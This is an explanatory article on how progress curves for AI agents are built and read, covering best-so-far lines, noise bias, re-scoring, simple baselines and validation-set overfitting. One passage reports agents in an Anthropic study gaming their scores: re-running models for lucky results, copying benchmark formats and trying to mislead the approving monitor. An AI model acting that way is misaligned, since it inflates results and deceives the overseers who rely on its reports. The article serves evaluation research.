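# Score-versus-time and score-versus-cost curves for AI agents: how they are made and what they show

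## What a progress curve for an AI agent plots

A progress curve for an AI agent plots the best score the agent has reached so far on a task against the time, money or computation it has spent. Evaluators draw these curves for tasks that take hours and produce a numerical score, such as making a program run faster or training a small model to make fewer errors. They use the curves to compare agents, sometimes with human experts who did the same task. For *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected progress curves from 13 public sources, nine of which together hold more than 6,000 working sessions. Most of the curves look like staircases, with long flat stretches separated by sudden rises.

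### Agents, runs and attempts

A language model takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn one into an agent by placing it in a program that lets it use tools and act over many steps without a person directing each one. This program, called the scaffold (or "harness" in many papers), supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. In a programming task, the scaffold runs the commands the model writes, returns the output as text and prompts the model for the next command.

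A score therefore belongs to the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The scaffold can make a large difference. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 36 tasks in which an agent must improve a program that works but performs poorly. On 25 of them, the model Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in one scaffold and 0.64 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The higher-scoring scaffold came with instructions to keep optimising after the first working version.

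A run is one continuous session in which an agent works on a task. During a run, the agent reads files, edits code and tests ideas, and from time to time it submits a candidate solution for scoring. Each scored candidate is an attempt. Terms vary between papers. Anthropic calls a run a "trial", Xu and colleagues call it a "rollout", and others call an attempt a "candidate" or an "evaluation".

The score comes from an automatic evaluator, a program that runs the candidate and returns a number. It might time a piece of code or count a model's correct answers. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes a well-known agent scored this way, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch". The agent could change one file of training code for a small language model. After each change it ran an experiment of fixed length, and a single measurement showed whether the change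 had helped. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the training time.

A progress curve can rest on hundreds of scores, but few runs produce that many. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the data and code behind recent research papers, removed each paper's new method, and asked the agents to beat the older methods that remained. An agent built on GPT-5 made an average of 8.4 attempts per run at the main part of each task, and took about 99 minutes to reach its first.

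Every run also has a budget, which is a limit on hours, attempts, tokens or dollars. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one, and companies charge for the use of their models by the token. Garikaparthi and colleagues allowed 12 hours and $10 per run. The $10 paid for roughly 40 million tokens of reading and 0.4 million of writing. Agents typically read far more than they write because the model rereads much of its own history at every step.

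### Why long tasks produce curves

A short test question usually has a right answer. A grader marks the model's answer right or wrong, and the result for a hundred such questions is one percentage, with no intermediate results worth plotting.

Long optimisation tasks differ in that they give partial solutions a graded score and let the agent measure its work repeatedly before the session ends. In one AutoLab task, the agent receives a C program that performs attention, a central calculation in language models, in about 750 milliseconds. A human-written solution, which the agent never sees, takes 100 milliseconds. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, reduced the time to 18 milliseconds through 44 rounds of editing and measuring in roughly 40 minutes. Three other models stopped improving somewhere between 50 and 80 milliseconds. A pass/fail test with a threshold of 100 milliseconds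 would have given all four models the same result and would not have recorded the 44 rounds.

Pass/fail marking can also hide progress below the pass mark. Xu and colleagues chose graded scores partly because most submissions to their tasks score between the starting program and the human solution. If passing required matching the human solution, all of those submissions would count as failures.

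### A small example

Suppose an agent has to improve a program that an evaluator scores out of 100. The starting program scores 50, and a human expert's solution scores 60. The agent makes one attempt an hour for eight hours, and each attempt costs $10. The fourth attempt crashes and gets no score.

| Hour | Score of the attempt | Best so far | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (starting program) | 50 | $0 |
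| 1 | 52 | 52 | $10 |
| 2 | 49 | 52 | $20 |
| 3 | 58 | 58 | $30 |
| 4 | failed | 58 | $40 |
| 5 | 57 | 58 | $50 |
| 6 | 63 | 63 | $60 |
| 7 | 61 | 63 | $70 |
| 8 | 64 | 64 | $80 |

The chart has hours along the bottom and the score up the side. Each scored attempt is a dot above its hour, at 52, 49, 58, 57, 63, 61 and 64, and the crash is a cross at hour 4. The crash produced no score, so its cross can sit on the bottom edge. In *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, Yang and Cao (2026) also use dots for evaluations and crosses for crashes in a diagram of their search method.

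The best-so-far line runs over these markers. It starts at 50, steps up to 52 at hour 1, stays there through hour 2, and reaches 58 at hour 3. Then it lies flat until hour 6, when it jumps to 63, and it ends at 64. Yang and Cao write the rule as

R(n) = max { rᵢ : i ≤ n },

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i and R(n) is the height of the line after n attempts. If the starting program counts as attempt 0, the height after five attempts is the largest of 50, 52, 49, 58 and 57, which is 58. The failed attempt contributes nothing to the maximum.

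The expert's final score appears as a horizontal line at 60, usually dashed, across the chart. The agent's line rises above it at hour 6. The horizontal line doesn't show how many hours the expert worked.

The best-so-far line cannot fall, by construction. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on self-improving robot agents, cautions that its curves rise or stay level because the method keeps the best version, even when individual revisions score lower. The markers do fall, in real runs as in the invented one. *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a test of agents that prepare training data for other models, followed 23 cases in which the agent continued after its best attempt. The last attempt scored below that peak in 18 cases and equalled it in the other five.

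*La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports a laboratory run in almost the same format as the table above. The agent tried to raise the yield of a chemical reaction, and its log lists each measured yield beside the best yield so far. The first experiment yielded nothing and the second yielded 30.04%. The best of the next six reached only 27.64%. On a chart, the line for the best yield so far would rise once, at the second experiment, and then stay flat, with markers for the six later results below it.

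### Four charts that look alike

Several other charts also plot a score against effort or something similar, and readers easily confuse them. The charts differ in what happens between one point and the next.

A progress curve follows one agent through a single run on one task, and each point shows how far the agent had got by that time. Xu and colleagues plotted this for the attention task, with one line per model and dashed lines for the starting program and the human solution. Their lines descend because the vertical axis shows the program's running time, where less is better. The horizontal axis can also show tokens instead of hours. *PrimeScientist* (2026) plots two research agents' progress on one task against the number of tokens used, with thin lines for the individual attempts and thick lines for the best so far.

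A budget curve plots an agent's score against its token limit, which might be 1 million, 10 million or 50 million. For *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the token limit and recorded the share of tasks that agents solved at each limit. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks needed a limit of 10 million tokens or more. Although each of those tasks is pass/fail, the results form a curve because each point is an average over many tasks.

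A progress curve can be read as a budget curve if the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. In the invented run, the best score was 58 after $30 and 64 after $80, so under that condition a $30 budget would give a score of 58. But an agent that knew from the start that it had three hours might have skipped a slow experiment or settled for a safe improvement, and ended with a different score. Yang and Cao observe that researchers who vary the budget generally treat each setting as a separate experiment with its own final score.

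A cost chart shows each agent as a single dot, placed by its score and its cost. The eight-hour run becomes one dot at $80 and a score of 64, so the chart doesn't show the flat stretch between hours 3 and 6. Xu and colleagues plotted models this way, using average score and average cost per run. In another chart, they drew a line joining the dots for the same model in three different scaffolds. Although this line resembles a progress curve, its dots represent different scaffolds, not earlier and later stages of a run. Kimi K2.6, for instance, cost $0.40 a run in the scaffold where it scored 0.21 and $2.05 in the one where it scored 0.64.

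The horizontal axis can also show calendar time, with each model placed at its release date. Such a chart shows progress from one model to the next, not an agent's progress during a task. The vertical axis is often a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours for a 50% chance of success, and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. The agents themselves may take much less or much more time than a human would. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, bring METR's evaluations of public models up to November 2026.

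### What the chart-maker has already chosen

Even the small table above rests on four decisions, and a different chart-maker could have taken each of them differently.

Progress curves differ in which attempts they count. The crash at hour 4 takes up an hour and $10 in the table, but a curve that numbered only the valid attempts would have seven points and no gap. *RSIBench-Data* plots only valid attempts, in their original order. The log in *La Agente Óptima* leaves out a ninth experiment that the laboratory equipment had completed, because its result had not yet reached the file of analysed results. Some publishers don't release individual attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that EdgeBench, a collection of 12-hour agent runs on 134 tasks, gives only the running best, so outsiders can't add markers for each attempt.

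A progress curve also depends on which test data the scores come from. Many tasks have two scores. The agent sees a validation score during its run and uses it to decide what to do next, while the evaluator uses other data to compute a held-out score that the agent never sees. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) plots the best held-out score so far, so after the first valid solution, the line moves only when a new attempt beats that score. The AutoLab chart of the attention task instead shows running times that the agents reported during their work, although the benchmark's official scores come from held-out tests.

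The shape of a progress curve can depend on whether it is plotted against hours, attempts or dollars. In the invented run all three advance together, so the staircase has the same shape on each axis. Real attempts vary in length and price, and some systems make several at once. *AIM* (2026), which presents a system for managing an agent's research ideas, plots its results against both elapsed time and the number of executions. The system reached top scores in less time than its rivals, but it tended to need more executions to reach its best score.

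The last decision is where the score scale starts. The agent's rise from 50 to 64 over eight hours fills much more of the plot if the axis starts at 50, the starting program's score, than if it runs from 0 to 100. Some evaluators also rescale the scores. If the starting program counts as 0 and the expert as 1, the agent finishes at 1.4.

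## The best-so-far line and the attempt markers beneath it

The best-so-far line, R(n), is a running maximum and can't fall, so even an agent that learns nothing produces an improving line. Imagine one that forgets everything after each attempt and writes a new program from scratch. Its tenth program is no better on average than its first, but the line goes up whenever a score happens to beat all the earlier ones. If the scores all come from the same distribution, each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best of them, so attempt n sets a new record with probability 1/n. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of records,

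1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is 2.7 for eight attempts and 5.6 for 150, counting the first attempt as a record.

The records also move further apart. After a record at attempt n, there is an even chance that the line stays flat through attempt 2n. The line therefore looks like a staircase, with a few quick steps followed by longer and longer flat stretches. Most published progress curves look roughly like this, so the shape alone doesn't show that an agent learned from its earlier attempts.

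### How noise raises the line

Many evaluators return a slightly different score each time they test the same candidate. A program's running time depends on what else the computer is doing, and a small model trained twice from different random starting values makes different errors. The measured score of attempt i is then

rᵢ = q + σεᵢ,

where q is the candidate's true quality, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and εᵢ is a random number from the standard normal distribution.

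If all n attempts have the same true quality, the highest measured score is q plus σ times the largest of the n random numbers. Its expected value is

E[R(n)] = q + σeₙ,

where eₙ is the expected value of that largest number. The line therefore overstates the truth by σeₙ on average. All n numbers fall below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single one. Setting Φ(x)ⁿ to one half gives the median of the largest number, which is 1.39 for eight attempts and 2.60 for 150. The mean is slightly higher, as the table shows.

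| Equally good attempts | Upward bias, in standard deviations | Upward bias if the noise is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

Suppose the scores in the invented run have noise of 2 points. If all eight attempts had been exactly as good as the starting program, the line would still have ended at about 52.8 on average, or 52.7 with one attempt lost to a crash. It ended at 64, so noise accounts for little of the total rise.

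The end of the run is less certain. The last three programs scored 63, 61 and 64, and equally good programs could easily differ by that much. If these three are equally good, the best estimate of the final program's quality is their average, 62.7, which puts it 2.7 points above the expert's 60 instead of 4.

Noise can also keep the line flat while the agent improves. Suppose the best program so far has a true quality of 62 but got a lucky score of 64. A new program with a true quality of 63 is a real improvement, but it will score above 64 only 31% of the time. Otherwise, the chart shows it as an attempt that didn't help.

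The bias is smaller when attempts differ in quality, because the highest score then depends more on quality and less on noise. If the true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by σ²eₙ/√(σ² + τ²) on average. With noise of 2 points and a spread in quality of 6, the bias for 150 attempts drops from 5.3 points to 1.7. The bias is therefore most troublesome late in a search, if the agent is making small variations on one good solution with similar scores.

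### 1,601 methods from automated researchers

Some agents make well over a hundred attempts at a problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

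Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. In each round, an agent read the shared leaderboard and the other agents' results, searched the web, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. Each method was a program that trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A monitoring model had to approve the code before training began. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see. The agents produced 1,601 methods in all.

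The score came from three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training had closed. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on even one benchmark. The evaluator also tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at any of them.

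The resulting chart has ten panels, one per behaviour. Each panel shows every method in the order the agents proposed it, with dots for valid methods and crosses for disqualified ones. The line follows the best valid method so far, so a cross can sit above it. A star marks the winner. The share of the gap that the winning methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy, after 221 methods, to 96% for reward hacking, after 44. Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The counts printed on the panels add up to 1,660, but the text gives the total as 1,601.

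When Chen and colleagues compare the agents' winning methods with ideas from human researchers, they acknowledge that noise biases the agents' figure upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Their benchmarks average about 200 test examples each, and a success rate near 50% on 200 independent examples has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the best of 150 equally good methods would then look about 9 points better than it was.

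That figure is only a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, because the real score combines several benchmarks and the real methods differed in quality. A 9-point bias would matter a great deal for the 26% result but very little for the 96% one. The top method also beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours on test data the agents never saw, which is separate evidence that the gains were not all luck.

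Some of the agents tried to exploit the noise. Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent copied a benchmark's format into its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans (some cases fell into more than one category). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, and none became a reported winner.

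Re-running worked better than the other tricks because the leaderboard keeps the highest score. A program with a true quality of 62 and noise of 2 points will reach a best score of about 64.8 if the evaluator tests it eight times. More repetitions push the best score further above the true quality, whereas the average, which scientists report when they repeat experiments, gets closer to it.

### What the markers show

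Two very different runs can have the same best-so-far line. The invented agent scored 52, 49, 58, a crash, 57, 63, 61 and 64. A second agent that scored 52, 41, 58, a crash, 44, 63, 39 and 64 would have the same line. But the first agent's later attempts stay within 2 points of its best score so far, while the second agent alternates between good programs and poor ones. Someone who needs a single excellent program might not care about the difference, but someone who can run only one or two more attempts would prefer the first agent.

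The chart in *autoresearch* (Karpathy, March 2026) shows this kind of detail. *Autoresearch* limits each experiment to five minutes of training, after which the agent keeps or discards its change. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. The score measures how well the trained model predicts text, and lower is better.

Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the labels of the chart, which is titled "83 Experiments, 15 Kept Improvements". Green dots mark experiments whose changes the agent kept, and grey dots mark those whose changes it discarded. Short labels name the kept changes, such as halving the amount of text the model processes per training step. The first label is "baseline", so the 15 kept improvements may include the starting program.

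When the agent discards a change, it goes back to the last version of the code it kept, but the change stays in the log, a table with a row for each experiment. Each row gives the score, the memory used, whether the agent kept the change and a short description. The grey dots come from these rows. If the agent had saved only the code it kept, the chart would have shown 15 improvements and none of the dozens of discarded experiments.

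With the full count, a reader can calculate the hit rate, the share of attempts that improved on the best so far. For this chart it is 15 in 83, or 18%. By the formula for expected records, 83 equally good experiments that differed only by noise would set about five records, counting the first, so noise alone is unlikely to explain fifteen. The improvements could still have come from blind trial and error, because many random changes will improve a program that is poorly tuned to begin with.

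Individual kept changes are less reliable than the total improvement. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that some gains from one session did not replicate in the next, and Karpathy remarked that "these things are fragile". A 5% warm-up, in which training starts with small adjustments that gradually grow, failed to reproduce even though the chart labels it as a kept improvement. A different random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, didn't help in the later session either. Changing the seed doesn't alter the model's design, so any gain from it is luck, as it was for Anthropic's agents.

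Markers also help explain a flat stretch. In the invented run, the line is flat between hours 3 and 6, and the markers there are a crash and a 57, 1 point below the best. The same flat line could have come from three crashes, several bold ideas that scored 30, or no submissions at all. Crashes might point to a problem with the scaffold, while a series of near misses might mean that the agent had reached the limit of its approach.

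A low failure rate can mean that an agent is barely searching. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested nine search methods on Karpathy's task. In one, an agent chose values for 14 settings and could not edit the code. It ran out of memory in only 1% of its trials, but it kept trying very similar values and improved the score only from about 0.991 to 0.9904. Random search ran out of memory in 56% of its trials and still did better, at 0.9873. On a chart with markers, the agent's dots would form a narrow band with almost no crosses.

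The dots can also show whether typical attempts get better. In the invented run, the first three scores average 53 and the last three 62.7. Chen and colleagues also found that later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones. A rising trend rules out an agent that starts from scratch each time, but it doesn't prove that the agent's ideas improved. If each attempt is a small change to the best program so far, the dots will follow the line upwards even if the changes are no cleverer than before. A better test is to compare each attempt with the version it modified.

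### What counts as a cross

A cross usually marks an attempt that doesn't count, but the reason varies. Yang and Cao use crosses for crashes. Chen and colleagues use them for methods that ran without crashing but damaged the model's other abilities. Ferreira and colleagues gave each failed trial a score of 100, whereas working models score about 1, so that the search software would learn to avoid such settings. If plotted to scale, a single failure would squash all the other points at the bottom of the chart.

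The choice of threshold also matters. In Chen and colleagues' study, the evaluator disqualified a method only if the trained model's confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With their sample sizes, this rule catches drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the model's instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten appear on the chart as valid. According to the paper, the check rules out a collapse but does not show that the model's abilities stayed the same.

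If an evaluator accepts an invalid attempt, the best-so-far line can show a false record until a later attempt beats it. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in a task about scheduling database transactions. The winning program scored 5.06 times as high as the best program from a simple baseline, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst-affected run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick. When the researchers re-ran the programs and required all 300 transactions, the advantage fell to a factor of 1.02.

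### Attempts that leave no marker

Even a chart of every scored attempt leaves out part of the search. Each of Anthropic's agents ranked a few candidate methods before writing up its first choice, and the evaluator scored only code that the monitor had approved, so the dropped candidates and rejected programs have no markers. An agent might also test ten versions privately and submit only the best. Its chart would then show one success in one attempt, rather than one success in ten.

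Private tests also make the noise bias harder to estimate. The estimate depends on how many candidates the agent chose from, and there may be far fewer dots than candidates.

People who publish charts also leave things out. *VLM data autoresearch* maps an agent's experiments with training data for a model that handles both images and text. The map shows a baseline and 19 completed experiments but omits failed launches and everything from before a clean-up of the project, as noted on the page. The page also includes a warning not to make much of small differences between experiments, since the order of the training data and the noise between runs could move the results substantially.

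*autoresearch needs a contract*, an account of an agent-run project to improve a game-playing program, argues for putting kept, discarded and invalid trials on one plot. One batch of 864 games ran with settings that nobody had requested. The project excluded the batch from its estimates of playing strength but kept it in the record, reasoning that dead ends help explain the final procedure. The account adds that the line on such a plot does not measure progress in intelligence.

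Attempt markers don't show runs that were never published. If a developer runs an agent five times and publishes only the most impressive chart, every marker on it may be genuine, but the chart still shows a run selected as the best of five.

### Checking a gain, and what the check costs

The simplest way to correct the noise bias is to score the winner again and report only the new scores. These scores played no part in choosing the winner, so they have no upward bias. With noise of 2 points, the average of four new scores has a standard error of 1 point, and reducing that to half a point takes 16 scores. If each new score in the invented run cost $10, the same as an attempt, four would add $40 to an $80 run.

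A re-score can mean testing the same trained model again, which removes the luck in testing, or retraining the model from a new random seed, which also removes the luck in training. Retraining takes much more processor time, about 30 minutes for each of Anthropic's methods.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied systems that design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. The systems had scored each scaffold on three passes through the questions and picked the highest scorer. When Gideoni and colleagues re-scored the chosen scaffolds with ten passes, accuracy fell for every automated search method. On new questions, all of the chosen scaffolds did worse than simply asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

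Scoring every candidate precisely would be expensive. They estimate that bringing the standard deviation down to half a percentage point would take more than 60 passes per question, at over 20 times the usual cost. They suggest scoring every candidate roughly at first and re-scoring only the top 20%. This costs about half as much as scoring everything carefully, but a good candidate with an unlucky first score will still drop out.

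Evaluators can instead require a gain larger than the noise. If each score has noise of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2√2, or 2.8 points. A cautious rule might accept a new best only if it beats the last accepted score by twice that, 5.7 points. In the invented run, this rule would accept only the 58 at hour 3 and the 64 at hour 8. It would reject the 63 at hour 6, even though a 5-point gain over the 58 was probably a real improvement.

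The rule needs no extra computation, but it slows the search. It would suit autoresearch badly because that agent advances through a series of small adjustments to the training code. Even with the rule, about 2% of comparisons between equally good programs would pass the test by luck, so a long search may accept a few false improvements.

### Simple searches with the same budget

Re-scoring can confirm that the winning program is good, but not that the agent's reasoning found it, because a simpler search with the same resources might have done just as well. Critics raised this point about autoresearch. According to Fortune, some said Karpathy had largely rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods technology companies have used for years to automatically tune machine-learning systems. Karpathy replied that some of those methods were not nearly as powerful as his agent.

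Ferreira and colleagues tested this by giving each method 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor and repeating each search three times. The results below are averages of the best score from each search, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Best score | Standard deviation across searches |
|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | about 0.991 | – |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent that edits the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
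| TPE, a classical tuning method | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Hybrid of a classical method and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

Random search improved the starting score by about 0.004 and the agent improved it by 0.014, so the agent's success did not come just from trying many things. But the agent effectively tied with TPE, a method from 2011 that uses no language model. It trailed TPE by only 0.0002, a tenth of the variation between searches, and each method had three searches. Ferreira and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent falls short of the best classical methods.

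The comparison helped the language models by not counting their thinking time towards the 24 hours, and it helped the classical methods by limiting their search to 14 settings, within ranges that people had chosen. The results date from March 2026, and agents have improved since.

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, with two much simpler procedures. In an evolutionary search, a program repeatedly gives a language model some of the best solutions so far and prompts it to improve them. The first simpler procedure samples many independent solutions from the model and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score.

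With $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and working in rounds did so on six. With 50 attempts per problem, both procedures beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems. Cost limited ShinkaEvolve to one run per mathematical problem, so luck may have decided some of the individual results. The overall pattern still suggests that much of ShinkaEvolve's complexity added little.

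The result of comparing two methods can depend on how their budgets are matched. Researchers often give each method the same number of attempts, but Oved and colleagues found that an attempt in an evolutionary search used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because its prompt includes earlier programs. They analysed 600 runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks, and compared them with independent sampling for the same number of tokens. In 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, evolution's advantage was 5% or less, and in one of those 12, sampling did slightly better.

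In the other three combinations, evolution beat sampling by 23% to 28%. All three involved the same geometry problem, which is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that improving a good program keeps helping on this problem, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. The margins may understate evolution's advantage, because its scores were still rising at the largest budget they could compare, while sampling's had nearly stopped.

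*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes another task where building on earlier attempts helps. The task is to write programs that control how a mobile network divides its capacity. Over 64 attempts per run, independent prompting gained little after the first few, while all the evolutionary versions kept improving. Each method had the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens, so evolution probably used more computation. But if prompting had already levelled off, more samples would have done little to close the gap.

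In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of evolutionary methods changed as the budget grew. On one task, the method that ranked worst with a single run ranked best when each method had forty. A fair test therefore needs several budgets and many runs, which quickly becomes expensive. In the token comparison, forty runs of one method on one task used between 108 million and 309 million tokens. Gideoni and colleagues ran far smaller searches and still spent more than $70 on each mathematical problem.

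## Validation scores and held-out scores

Scoring a program again corrects a lucky result only if the luck varies between measurements. Suppose a model is scored on a fixed set of 1,000 questions and always gives the same answers. Its score will be the same every time. But the questions are only a sample of those the model might face, and a model that happens to do better on them than on others will look better than it is.

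An agent that receives a score after each attempt tends to keep the changes that raise it. Some of those changes improve the model in general and others suit only these 1,000 questions, but the agent can't tell from the score which are which. Statisticians call the result adaptive overfitting, "adaptive" because each attempt depends on the scores of earlier ones. Evaluators keep a held-out set because only new examples can reveal this overfitting.

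### How scores leak the test data

Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions, has long had this problem. Its participants predict labels, such as yes or no, for examples whose true labels the organiser withholds. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score on some of these labels, and the organiser uses the rest for the final ranking.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant could climb such a leaderboard without looking at the examples. The participant submits random guesses, keeps the ones that score above 50% (about half), and sets each label by majority vote among them. Each kept submission agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

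In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels counted towards the public leaderboard. By a rough calculation, if someone made 500 random submissions and took a majority vote of those that scored above 50%, the vote would score about 58% on those 4,000 labels, while the best single submission would score only about 52%. On the other 8,000 labels, the vote would still score 50%. The leaderboard reports every score correctly to five decimal places, so measurement noise does not explain the gap.

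Scoring error can grow faster with the number of attempts when the attempts can respond to earlier scores. For k programs chosen in advance and a test set of n examples, the largest error in any score grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each program can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k / n). Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the error by about 1.4 in the first case and by as much as 10 in the second.

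Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The participant sees the best-so-far line but not the attempt markers. By the formula for expected records, 500 random submissions would set only about seven new bests, even with no margin, so the participant would have about seven useful submissions to combine instead of 250.

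The proof works by counting the different histories a participant could see. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is η, the published score can improve only about 1/η times, which limits the number of histories and so the number of programs that could result from them. The error in the best score is then at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n, however the participant chooses each submission.

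Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. The participants had overfitted very little, so this test shows that the Ladder does little harm but not that it helps. The Ladder protects less well if one participant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel agents that share their results would cause the same problem.

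Other kinds of feedback leak more information. *VERSE* (2026), which presents a system for improving agents' scaffolds, gives upper limits on the information in each round of feedback. The table shows the limits that the paper's formulas give for a validation set of 100 tasks.

| Feedback after each round | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| None | 0 bits |
| Whether the score improved | 1 bit |
| The number of tasks solved | 6.7 bits |
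| Which tasks changed from failure to success or back | 158 bits |

A full record of the agent's work on each validation task would reveal far more. But withholding detailed results can make it harder for an agent to work out which changes to keep.

### How much agents overfit in practice

These limits describe the worst case, and ordinary research rarely comes close to it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes earlier studies of test data that human researchers had reused for years. In one, a team built new versions of two popular image-recognition test sets. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but models that scored higher on the old images mostly scored higher on the new ones too. A review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little overfitting.

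Bertran and colleagues then tested agents running on Claude Opus. The agents trained models on eight datasets, making up to several hundred attempts on each and receiving a validation score after every attempt. Validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight. In a second set of runs, the agents were told only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. Held-out results were as good or slightly better, so the agents in the first set seem to have made little use of the exact scores.

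The proposed explanation is that good solutions have short descriptions. A second agent, given the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens, matched the first agent's validation score at 38 of 41 points where that score had improved. A 32-token summary can specify a model and a few settings, but it is too short to encode the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Many trained their models directly on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Summaries of 128 tokens failed to reproduce the gains at each of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

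Agents can also overfit without being told to if the validation set is very small. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) tested a system that revised its own memory and how it selected evidence for answering questions. The system used the same 20 examples to propose changes and to decide which to keep. Its validation score rose by as much as 24.4 points, averaged over five runs. On 100 test questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the system was 2.2 points below its starting score. A loss that small on 100 questions could be due to chance, but the 24-point gain clearly did not carry over to the test questions.

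### AutoResearchExam

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, measures this difference on 29 open-ended machine learning tasks, such as making a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors. Agents have 24 hours, no internet access and as many submissions as they like. After each submission, the agent receives its validation score and the time remaining. When a submission sets a new validation record, the evaluator also scores it on hidden tests but never shows the agent the result.

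Each run therefore produces two curves. One is the best validation score so far, and the other is the hidden-test score of that same submission. For the invented run from the earlier sections, they might look like this:

| Hour | Best validation score so far | Hidden-test score of the same submission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 51 |
| 3 | 58 | 57 |
| 6 | 63 | 61 |
| 8 | 64 | 60 |

The validation curve can't fall, but the hidden-test curve drops from 61 to 60 at hour 8. The new submission did better on the validation data and worse on the hidden data, and the agent, which could see only the validation score, kept it. Bespoke Labs' own example, a run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the text-generation task, has a drop of this kind.

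A line that follows the best held-out score, like the one in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, would have stayed at 61, but picking the program with that score requires looking at the held-out data. The paired curve shows the quality of the program the agent would have handed over at each moment.

To rank the models, Bespoke Labs uses the area under the hidden-test curve, divided by the length of the run:

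AUARC = (r₁Δt₁ + r₂Δt₂ + … + rₘΔtₘ) / T.

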